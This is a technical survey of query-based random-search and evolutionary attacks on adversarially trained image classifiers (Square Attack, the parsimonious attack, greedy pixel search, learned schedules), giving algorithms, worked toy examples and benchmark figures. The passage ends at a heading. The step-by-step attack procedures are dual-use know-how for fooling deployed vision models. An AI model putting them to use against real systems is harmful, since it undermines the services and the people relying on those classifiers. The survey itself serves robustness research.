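# Evolutionary and random-search attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers: accuracy loss and compute cost

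## Adversarial training, robust accuracy and what a search without gradients can see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that an image classifier gives the wrong answer. Ordinary neural networks have almost no resistance to such images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a normally trained network labels 94.78% of the untouched test images correctly and 0% once an attacker has altered them, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this kind of resistance. The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on altered images until small alterations no longer change most of its answers.

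Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error fastest. Computing it requires the network's internal weights. Evolutionary and random-search attacks work without the gradient by trying changes, checking the results and keeping what works. Random search generates trial changes by a fixed rule, and local search tries small modifications of the best solution so far. Particle swarm optimisation moves a population of candidates towards the best positions any of them has found, and differential evolution builds new candidates from the differences between old ones. NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm for problems with two or more competing goals.

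Researchers have used all of these methods against adversarially trained classifiers. Some methods search for the altered pixels themselves, while others search for a good order in which to run existing gradient attacks, which requires full access to the network. Accuracy and cost figures from one kind of search do not apply to the other.

### The attack and the defence as one optimisation problem

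A classifier f takes an image x and returns a score for each class; its answer is the class with the highest score. Let y be the correct class and L a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A3D*, write the attack as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is its budget. The norm ‖·‖ is usually the l∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255.

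These budgets are conventions, and Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that 8/255 is unrealistically strong for such small pictures. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and put a simple detector in front of it that looks only at the frequency content of the incoming image. The benchmark's standard attack fooled the network on every image, but the detector caught all of the altered images. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network, also succeeded every time, and about 53% of its images got past the detector. Robust accuracy at 8/255 thus describes resistance to an attacker who does not need to avoid detection. The network had no adversarial training, so the experiment bears on how realistic the budget is, not on how well trained defences hold up.

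Adversarial training wraps a second optimisation around the first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, give the usual form, where θ stands for the network's weights:

minimise over θ the sum, over all training images (x, y), of the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of a gradient attack on each batch of images (the inner maximisation), then updates the weights on the resulting images as in ordinary training (the outer minimisation). Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. When they fine-tuned a mid-sized network on ImageNet, using three attack steps instead of one doubled the computation for fine-tuning. Accuracy under attack rose from 50.6% to 52.5%, and accuracy on untouched images fell from 75.0% to 73.0%.

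That last loss is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard were, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. On ImageNet the gap was 8.5 points. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack.

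Adversarial training solves its inner problem with gradients, so the network learns to resist the perturbations that a gradient attack finds within a few steps. A search that doesn't use gradients might find others, which is one reason to study such searches even when gradients are available.

### The gradient attacks that serve as yardsticks

The oldest and cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

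x_adv = clip( x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)) )

The clipping keeps colour values in their valid range. The sign appears because, if the loss were linear, the best change under an l∞ limit would move each colour value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Because the loss is not linear, a single step often misses the best change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

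x_{t+1} = project( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x_t), y)) )

The projection pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Most users start from a random point within the budget, and may restart several times from different points. Most adversarial training uses PGD as the attack in its inner loop.

Other attacks keep this skeleton and change a part. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner changed the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, has a gradient close to zero when the network is very confident of the right answer, which leaves the attacker with little to follow. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss works on the raw class scores z instead and measures the margin

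max over i ≠ y of z_i, minus z_y

which is negative as long as the correct class leads and positive once a wrong class has overtaken it. A constant, κ, sets how big a lead the wrong class should have before further progress stops counting. Carlini and Wagner originally built a complete attack around this loss, with its own way of keeping the perturbation small, but many later studies plug the loss into PGD and still call the result CW.

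Momentum variants follow the sign of a decaying sum of past gradients, so that one odd gradient does not misdirect the search. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes this as improving stability and transferability, meaning success against a different network from the one that supplied the gradients. An ordinary attack pushes towards whichever wrong class looks nearest, while a multi-targeted attack makes a separate attempt at each wrong class and keeps any that works, which can mean nine attempts per image on CIFAR-10.

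AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, packages four attacks into one standard evaluation that needs no tuning. Its parts run in a fixed order:

1. APGD-CE is PGD with cross-entropy loss and a step size that adjusts itself.
2. Targeted APGD uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network cannot look robust merely because its scores are very large or very small.
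3. Targeted FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the nearest point at which the answer changes.
4. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients at all.

As Lorenz and colleagues explain, each attack in AutoAttack receives only the images that the earlier attacks failed to flip. Square Attack runs last, so any image it flips is one on which three gradient attacks had failed.

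### What a robust accuracy does and does not establish

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Djilani and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no efficient method is known. Evaluators instead attack the model. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't prove that the image is robust, since a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. If random search leaves a model at 70% and PGD leaves it at 50%, the true value is at most 50%, and random search missed perturbations that PGD found.

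The bound is much looser for some models than for others. One model in the RobustBench table, built on a neural differential equation, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when evaluators also tried perturbations made on the network from which it derives. In contrast, adding a multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack lowered a large 2021 model's score only from 66.58% to 66.56%, a difference of two images in 10,000. A very few models also have a lower bound. A small five-layer network with a mathematical guarantee has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. The guarantee comes with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

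Many studies of search methods instead report an attack success rate, the share of attacked images whose classification the attack changes. This rate depends on which images the denominator includes. In *RobustBench*, the guide to the leaderboard's software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show the arithmetic with a small run on 50 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained network from 2019. The network classifies 46 of the 50 correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. APGD-CE makes it misclassify 19 of the 46, and a second version of APGD with the DLR loss makes it misclassify one of the remaining 27. That leaves 26 of the 50 images correctly classified, a robust accuracy of 52%.

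The success rate for this one run could be any of three numbers. Of the 46 images that were correct to begin with, the attack flipped 20, or 43.5%. Of all 50 images it flipped 40%. And after the attack the network was wrong on 24 of the 50, or 48%, which counts as successes four images that needed no attack. The first version is the most informative, and it converts easily:

success rate on correctly classified images = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

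With the figures above, the success rate is 1 − 0.52/0.92 = 0.435. The common shortcut, success rate = 1 − robust accuracy, holds only for a model with 100% clean accuracy. Djilani and colleagues define success differently, counting every image whose prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

The same run also shows the bound tightening. A plain PGD attack had given 58% accuracy on the same 50 images, with three more images still classified correctly than after the two APGD attacks. Fifty images are far too few to rate the network, which scores 59.53% on the full test set under the complete AutoAttack.

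### The best models at present

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy found for each, whether by AutoAttack or by an attack tailored to the model. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leader is WideResNet-94-16, a very wide residual network from 2024 trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, a Swin-L transformer leads the table in Croce and colleagues, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. The runner-up has 59.56% robust accuracy, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 used in the evaluation.

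Bunzel gives higher figures of 75.28% for CIFAR-10 and 62.12% for ImageNet, both for MeanSparse, a method that adds an extra operation to an already trained network. Those scores come from AutoAttack, the standard evaluation, alone. When evaluators used a smooth substitute for the extra operation to compute the gradient, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell to 73.10%. The best known estimate for the ImageNet model is 58.92%. AutoAttack alone therefore overstated the accuracy of these models, which are near the top of the table, by two to three points.

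The leaderboard is also out of date. Bunzel found in July 2026 that its newest model dated from 2024. It omits the ImageNet model of Wang and colleagues, which has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion images. That model reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, over 11 points above the leaderboard's top model. This is the better figure to use for the state of the art on ImageNet, although it comes from AutoAttack, not from an attack tailored to the model.

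Most published tests of evolutionary and random-search attacks were done on much older models. The table gives some reference points, and its last column is calculated from the two before it using the conversion formula.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (best known) | Correct images flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | – | 94.78% | 0.00% | 100% |
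| | First PGD adversarial training, WideResNet-34-10 | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
| | Training with extra unlabelled images, WideResNet-28-10 | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 33.6% |
| | Current leader, WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | – | 76.52% | 0.00% | 100% |
| | Fast adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 2020 | 55.62% | 26.24% | 52.8% |
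| | PGD adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 45.4% |
| | Current leader, Swin-L | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24.1% |

An attack that removes 40 points of accuracy from the 2018 CIFAR-10 model roughly matches AutoAttack. Removing 40 points from the current leading model would be twice the largest loss any attack has achieved on it.

Croce and colleagues admit to the leaderboard only defences that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input and run no optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude most cases of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The listed models are therefore those on which gradient attacks work well and a search without gradients has the least to add.

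### Searching pixels and searching sequences

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients, while in a black-box attack the attacker sees only the model's outputs. A black-box attack is score-based if those outputs include the class scores, and decision-based if they include only the chosen class. The compute an attack uses is usually counted in queries, where one query is one forward pass through the network on one image.

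A gradient gives the attacker far more information than a query. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and one gradient gives the direction in which to change each one. A query returns ten class scores for the one change the attacker tried. Estimating a single gradient by changing one value at a time would take 3,073 queries, or more than 150,000 for an ImageNet picture at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. PGD gets the same information at each step from one forward and one backward pass. In the decision-based setting, most queries close to the original image return its original label. Adversarial training weakens the signal further because it pushes the network towards scores that barely change when the image is altered within the budget.

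Pixel search works under these restrictions, searching for the perturbation itself with only queries and no gradients. Sequence search has little in common with pixel search beyond the choice of optimiser. It looks for a good attack sequence, a list of gradient attacks that run one after another on the same images. Sun and colleagues let the search choose each attack's type, loss function, magnitude, step count and restarts, and they score each candidate sequence by the robust accuracy it leaves and the time it takes.

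| | Pixel search | Sequence search |
|---|---|---|
| What the search varies | The perturbation of one image | The list of gradient attacks and their settings |
| What the attacker must know | The class scores, or only the chosen class | The whole model, including its gradients |
| What one evaluation costs | One query: a forward pass on one image | A run of the whole sequence on a set of images, with a forward and a backward pass per step and image |
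| What comes out | An adversarial example | A recipe that can run on further images |

Evaluating one candidate takes far more compute in a search over attack sequences than in a pixel search. A sequence of three PGD attacks with 50 steps each, tested on 1,000 images, can take 150,000 forward and backward passes, while a candidate in a pixel search takes a single forward pass. The sequence search is still practical because it considers far fewer candidates and the best sequence can be reused on other images, whereas a pixel search starts again with every image.

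People often confuse pixel search with sequence search because both use the same optimisers. "Differential evolution against an adversarially trained network" could describe either, and so could "evolutionary attack". The best-known comparison of all five methods on adversarially trained models, by Sun and colleagues, is a sequence search, so its accuracy figures are for white-box attacks and don't measure what an attacker limited to queries could do. When a paper's title doesn't make clear which kind of search it covers, the unit used for compute is a good clue, because work on pixel search nearly always reports queries per image, while work on sequence search reports gradient evaluations or hours.

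## Random search and local search over pixels

The most widely used pixel search is Square Attack, the last of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (*Square Attack*, 2019) built it on random search, a very simple optimisation method from 1963. Nearly all of the attack's efficiency comes from the kind of random change it tries.

### How Square Attack works

Square Attack is score-based. It tries to lower the margin loss

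L = f_y(x̂) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x̂)

where x̂ is the altered image. This is the Carlini-Wagner margin with the sign reversed, so it turns negative once the network is wrong. The attack runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, move each of the three colour channels up by ε or down by ε at random.
2. Take the side length of the next square from a fixed schedule, and pick a random position for the square.
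3. Draw one sign per colour channel and set the perturbation everywhere in the square to +ε or −ε accordingly.
4. Query the network. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and otherwise restore the old values.
5. Go back to step 2 until the margin is negative or the query budget runs out.

Every colour value therefore stays at the edge of the budget, except where that would take it outside the range from 0 to 255. Successful l∞ perturbations usually look like this anyway, and the restriction makes the search much smaller. At 8/255, Square Attack uses only two of the 17 possible whole-number changes to each colour value.

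The schedule has one free parameter, the initial value of p, which is the share of the image's pixels that a square covers. For a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, and it rescales these points for other budgets. With an initial p of 0.05 and a 224×224 ImageNet image, the squares start 50 pixels wide and shrink to 35, 25, 18, 13, 9, 6, 4 and finally 3 pixels, so later squares refine the coarse pattern that the earlier ones made.

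A toy example shows the steps. Take a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels, all with the value 100, and let ε be 8, so that each pixel ends at 92 or 108. The clean margin is 1.5. Raising a pixel by 8 changes the margin by the amount in this grid, and lowering it by 8 has the opposite effect:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Row 2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
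| Row 3 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Row 4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The attacker can't see the grid, only the margin after each query. One possible run, with squares of side 2, goes like this:

| Query | Proposal | Pixels that change | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes: columns 1 and 3 at 108, columns 2 and 4 at 92 | All | 1.3 | Starting point |
| 2 | Rows 1–2, columns 1–2 to 108 | Column 2, rows 1–2 | 0.3 | Keep |
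| 3 | Rows 3–4, columns 2–3 to 108 | Column 2, rows 3–4 | 0.9 | Discard |
| 4 | Rows 1–2, columns 3–4 to 92 | Column 3, rows 1–2 | −0.1 | Misclassified, stop |

In query 2, column 1 was already at 108, so only two pixels change. Each goes from 92 to 108, twice the step in the grid, so the margin changes by 2 × (−0.2 − 0.3) = −1.0. An attacker with the gradient would know all sixteen signs at once and could reach a margin of −1.1 in a single FGSM step. That works here because the toy network is linear. In a real network, the effects of pixels interact, so the grid changes each time the attack keeps a square.

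### Why squares, and why one sign per colour

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their design choices on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, using 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at most 10,000 queries per image. Every version in the table fooled the network on all the images it had classified correctly, so they differ only in how many queries they needed.

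| Shape of the update | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent for each value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | Independent for each value | Random values | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent for each value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
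| Square | One per colour channel | Random values | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The fall from 401 queries to 73 comes entirely from the squares and the constant signs, because the 401-query version already starts from stripes. In the final attack, stripes cut the average from 91 queries to 73 and more than halve the median. Squares and constant signs help more together than separately. Using one sign per channel lowers the average by 15% when the changed pixels are scattered over the image (401 to 339), but by 52% when they form a square (153 to 73).

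Squares help because a convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels in each window. An update can change that sum most when it covers the whole window. If the attacker may change only a fixed number of pixels, the best shape is the one that contains the most complete windows, and Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that this is a square or the shape closest to one. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14 and a 2 × 18 strip contains none.

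The argument concerns the largest possible change in the first layer, and the actual change can be smaller. For example, an edge-detecting filter has positive and negative weights that cancel when every pixel under it changes by the same amount. Still, the measured ranking of squares, rectangles and scattered pixels agrees with the theory. The attack also worked on three networks with dilated filters, which skip pixels, using an average of 48 to 86 queries.

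Constant signs help because the gradient of an image classifier is often roughly constant over small regions. In such a region, all the changes in a single-sign square of side h push the loss the same way, so their combined effect grows with h². The effects of independent signs mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with h. For a square with a side of 50 pixels, using a single sign makes the effect roughly fifty times larger.

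The leading adversarially trained ImageNet models are transformers, so the filter argument does not directly apply to them. In the benchmark *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T both resist query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 does, so the lack of filters alone can't explain the transformer's advantage.

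An independent rerun in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) gave similar query counts, with an average of 78 on ResNet-50. Changing several squares at once raised the average to 84 queries for two squares and 194 for sixteen. One alternative halving schedule needed 92 queries and another needed 74. The improvement to 74 is small, since the original attack's average has a standard deviation of 2 queries between random seeds, and the same schedule was slower than the original on Inception v3. The starting size also had little effect. When Andriushchenko and colleagues varied this size, p, from 0.0125 to 0.4, the average stayed below 140 queries.

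These low query counts depend heavily on the perturbation budget and on whether the attack is targeted. The budget of 0.05 equals 12.75/255, more than three times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. At 4/255, the same undefended ResNet-50 took an average of 652 queries instead of 73. Targeted attacks, which must force one particular wrong answer, averaged 4,584 queries on Inception v3 at the 0.05 budget, compared with 197 for untargeted attacks.

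### What the convergence bound covers

Random search comes with a mathematical guarantee, though it applies to a simplified form of the attack. Let g be the loss as a function of the image and δ_t the random update at step t. The guarantee needs g to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The updates must average to zero and satisfy two conditions, where A and B are positive constants and γ_t is a step size:

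E‖δ_t‖² ≤ A γ_t²

E|⟨δ_t, v⟩| ≥ B γ_t ‖v‖ for every direction v

The upper condition limits the size of the updates. The lower one requires the updates to overlap somewhat, on average, with every direction, so they can't all be perpendicular to the gradient.

The proof rests on the rule that the attack keeps only improvements. Since a bad proposal costs nothing but a query, the loss falls in expectation at each step by at least half the average overlap between the update and the gradient, minus a penalty of (β/2) E‖δ_t‖² for curvature. Adding this up over T steps, with γ_t = γ/√T, gives

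min over t of E‖∇g(x_t)‖ ≤ 2/(γ B √T) · ( g(x₀) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ² A β / 2 )

The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so taking 100 times as many steps makes it ten times smaller. With enough steps, the search gets close to a point where the loss is flat.

Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the two conditions hold for squares with an independent sign for every value, the version that averaged 153 queries in the ablation. The final attack is faster but lacks the guarantee, because its single-sign squares can violate the conditions. If the gradient alternates between plus and minus like a checkerboard, a single-sign square of side 2 always covers two of each, so its overlap with the gradient is exactly zero.

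The theorem also leaves out the projection that keeps the image within the budget, and it doesn't apply to networks with the common ReLU activation, which isn't differentiable at zero. It requires updates to keep shrinking as T grows, but the smallest update in Square Attack moves at least one pixel by 2ε. Finally, on an adversarially trained network, the search can settle at a flat point where the margin is still positive, so the image isn't an adversarial example. The bound therefore doesn't predict how many images the attack will flip or how many queries it will take.

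### Greedy search over single pixels

Local search is more systematic than random search because it compares several changes before keeping any. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) describes an early version that works one pixel at a time and limits how many pixels change, but not how much each pixel's value changes.

They began by changing a single random pixel. With a very strong change, almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10 images were enough to make an undefended network go wrong. Those changes took the pixel far outside the range of valid colours, however, so the results were not real images. Their greedy search avoids this:

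1. Pick 10% of the pixel positions at random.
2. Change each of these pixels on its own, and record the probability that the network gives the correct class.
3. Choose the five pixels that lowered the probability most, and change them permanently. Multiply their values by 1.5, wrapping any value that leaves the valid range round to the other end.
4. If the network still gives the right answer, take the pixels in a square with a side of about 10 around each of the five as the next candidates, and return to step 2.

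The search runs for up to 150 rounds, and after changing a pixel it does not change that pixel again for the next 30 rounds. Each round after the first can use about 500 queries, so an image needs at most about 75,000 queries, although overlapping squares reduce the actual number.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, local search cut accuracy from 88.4% to 2.4% while changing an average of 3.75% of the pixels, or about 38, in the images it flipped. It took 0.68 seconds per successful image, compared with 0.01 seconds for FGSM, which left accuracy at 29.3%. These results don't show that local search is stronger than gradient attacks in general, because FGSM takes only one step and worked under a different kind of limit. FGSM also flipped no images on some undefended networks in the same study, which suggests that something was wrong with the baseline. On the deepest ImageNet network in the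 study, FGSM was the stronger attack, leaving 15.0% accuracy against 27.9% for local search.

The search also recovers some of the information in the gradient. More than 23% of the pixels it chose were among the 10% with the largest gradients, over twice the share expected by chance.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried adversarial training as a defence and report that it improved resistance to new attacks by only 1–2% on average. They suggest that images with a few sharply altered pixels are too unlike natural photographs for the training to generalise. Their experiment predates the PGD-based training that later became standard, and they give no detailed results for it, so it provides little evidence about the adversarially trained networks on today's leaderboards.

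### Flipping blocks between +ε and −ε

The parsimonious attack uses local search within the standard l∞ budget. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that it changed most colour values by +ε or −ε. They therefore searched only perturbations that change every value by +ε or −ε, an idea that Square Attack later adopted. The attack has to choose which set of values to change by +ε, and it changes the rest by −ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 possible choices, which is too many to try.

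The attack starts with the perturbation at −ε for every pixel and divides each colour channel into blocks. It measures how much flipping each block to +ε would raise the loss, and flips the blocks with the largest increases first. A second pass checks whether flipping any block back would raise the loss further. The attack then splits every block into four and repeats the process on the finer grid. On CIFAR-10 the blocks start at 4 × 4 pixels, giving 192 blocks across the three channels.

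Re-measuring every block after every flip would use too many queries, so the attack keeps a list of blocks sorted by their last measured gain and re-measures only the top one. If that block's new gain still exceeds the next block's old one, the attack flips it. Otherwise the block goes back into the list with its new value. This shortcut is exact if gains can only shrink as more blocks flip, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel counterexample showing that the loss isn't always submodular, so the usual guarantee for submodular problems, a third of the best possible value, holds only with a correction term. In their tests on CIFAR-10, local search nevertheless reached slightly higher losses than PGD.

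Suppose the parsimonious attack runs on the toy image from earlier, using four blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and the margin as the loss. It starts with every pixel at 92, where the margin is 2.1. Four more queries show that flipping the top-left block would lower the margin by 2.0 and flipping the bottom-right block would lower it by 1.2, while flipping either of the others would raise it by 1.0. The attack flips the top-left block, which lowers the margin to 0.1. It then re-measures the bottom-right block and flips it too, which brings the margin to −1.1, the lowest value possible. This takes six queries, two more than the run of Square Attack above, which had favourable draws but stopped at −0.1. The example suits the parsimonious attack because each block happens to contain pixels of one sign.

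Moon and colleagues tested the attack on an adversarially trained wide residual network for CIFAR-10, at 8/255 and with up to 20,000 queries per image. The success rates are measured on 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. NES (natural evolution strategies) estimates the gradient from the scores of randomly perturbed copies of the image. Bandits also estimates the gradient this way, but it reuses earlier estimates and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

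| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries | Average on images that NES also flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (white-box) | 47.2% | 20 gradient steps | – | – |
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 900 | 2,872 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 459 | 520 |
| Parsimonious attack | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 | 247 |

The last column is the fairest comparison of speed, because an attack that also flips difficult images has a higher overall average query count. On the images NES could flip, the parsimonious attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as NES and less than half as many as Bandits.

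The attack beat PGD by only eight images in 1,000, and PGD ran for only 20 steps. The strongest known attacks flip 49.5% of the correctly classified images on what appears to be the same network, the 2018 model in the table of reference points. Even so, the attack came within two percentage points of that figure using only the network's scores.

However, the attack required far more computation than PGD. The query averages evidently cover only successful attempts, and just over half of all attempts failed. If each failed attempt used all 20,000 queries, the average over all images would be about 11,000 queries, compared with 20 forward and backward passes for PGD.

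Square Attack, a later method, needed fewer queries than the parsimonious attack on undefended networks. On Inception v3, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, it averaged 197 queries and failed on 0.3% of images, compared with 722 queries and 1.5% for the parsimonious attack. Both change square blocks of pixels, but the parsimonious attack keeps them on a fixed grid, whereas Square Attack can place them anywhere.

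### Learning the schedule

The query counts at which Square Attack halves p were chosen by hand, and AutoAttack uses different ones. AutoAttack's version starts with p = 0.8 and stops after 5,000 queries, but it halves p on a schedule meant for 10,000, so it stops before reaching the smallest squares. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaces the fixed schedule with two small neural networks that adjust the search as it runs.

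One network sets the size of the next square from the number of queries so far and the share of recent proposals that succeeded. The other sets the probability of each of the eight possible colours from how often that colour has worked so far. The colours are the combinations of +ε and −ε in the three channels. The squares' positions remain random. Both networks have two hidden layers of ten units.

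Training the two small networks requires gradients. Yatsura and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ran Square Attack on it for 1,000 queries per image, with full access to the model. They trained the small networks to make each proposal raise the loss as much as possible immediately, because optimising the whole attack at once would have given extremely noisy gradients. The attack then needs only class scores from its targets, so it is still a black-box attack. However, the attacker must first have their own adversarially trained network.

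They then attacked 16 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, using 1,000 test images. The table shows robust accuracy for one of them, the 2019 network trained with extra unlabelled images, which has 89.69% clean accuracy. The last column gives the gain over the better of the two manual schedules for each model, averaged across all 16 models.

| Queries | Original schedule | AutoAttack's schedule | Learned schedule | Average gain, 16 models |
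|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 79.0% | 78.0% | 74.6% | 4.29 points |
| 1,000 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 70.3% | 3.87 points |
| 2,500 | 68.2% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 1.63 points |
| 5,000 | 65.4% | 67.1% | 65.4% | 0.38 points |

The learned schedule makes the attack faster but hardly stronger. At 500 queries, it improved the attack by 3.1 to 5.6 points on every model. At 5,000 queries, the gain was only −0.1 to 1.0 points, and the accuracy of the network in the table was still almost six points above the 59.53% measured with AutoAttack. A poor schedule is therefore not the main reason random search leaves more images correctly classified than gradient attacks do.

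Most of the early gain comes from the learned square sizes. On another robust CIFAR-10 model, they alone lowered accuracy at 500 queries from 80.0% to 76.9%, and the learned colours added nothing. At 5,000 queries, the learned sizes were no better than the original schedule, and the learned colours contributed 0.4 points. The size network shrinks the squares more slowly while proposals keep succeeding, which a fixed schedule can't do. The colour network favours black and white squares, drawing each about 18% of the time instead of 12.5%.

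The learned behaviour carried over to other datasets without retraining. On two robust CIFAR-100 models, it lowered accuracy by a further 3.5 and 4.9 points at 500 queries, but by less than half a point at 5,000. On an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 at 4/255, with 63.4% clean accuracy, 5,000 queries left 45.8% accuracy instead of 48.1%. That gain is uncertain because the standard errors are over a point. Yatsura and colleagues claim improvements of up to 20%, but none of their gains on adversarially trained models is that large.

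### Newer variants

Every attack described so far sends the network hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images. Yatsura and colleagues point out that a service could stop most score-based attacks, including their own, by refusing a series of inputs that lie within a small distance of one another. Recent work therefore focuses largely on reducing the number of queries.

*Superpixel Attack* (2025) keeps the search purely query-based but replaces squares with superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels whose outlines follow the content of the image. *GreedyPixel* (2025) returns to changing individual pixels greedily, but decides which pixels to try first using a surrogate, a network that the attacker owns and whose gradients resemble the target's.

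Using surrogate networks reduces the number of queries more. Zheng and colleagues compared 29 query-based attacks and found that Square Attack was the best of the score-based attacks that rely on random search. The best score-based attack overall was MCG, which combines queries with information from surrogate networks, and PRGF, a similar method, came close. Both methods use gradients from surrogates rather than the target, so their results don't show what random search can achieve by itself. Query counts also exclude the considerable computation needed to train a surrogate.

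Square Attack's main relative among the methods without a surrogate is SimBA, which *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) places in the same random-search family. SimBA picks a direction at random from a fixed set and tries a small step forwards, then backwards. The directions are perpendicular, so a later step can't undo an earlier mistake. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested both attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, with a limit on the total (l2) size of the perturbation. SimBA failed on 12.7% of the images and Square Attack on 0.7%. However, Djilani and colleagues note that Square Attack's performance varies considerably between architectures and datasets, and that random proposals are inefficient when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer.

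## Particle swarms, differential evolution and other population methods over pixels

Square Attack and the parsimonious attack improve one perturbation at a time. A population method keeps several and combines what they have found. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, give the general procedure, which most of these methods follow in some form:

1. Create a starting population of candidates, usually at random, and give each a fitness score.
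2. Choose parents from the population, favouring those with better scores.
3. Make new candidates by altering the parents (mutation) or mixing them (crossover).
4. Score the new candidates, and decide which old and new ones enter the next generation.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a candidate succeeds or the budget runs out.

Each new candidate in a generation requires one query. With a budget of 10,000 queries, a population of 50 can run for 200 generations, while Square Attack can make up to 10,000 attempts to improve its single perturbation. A population is worth using only if information from some candidates helps improve others.

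### Particle swarms

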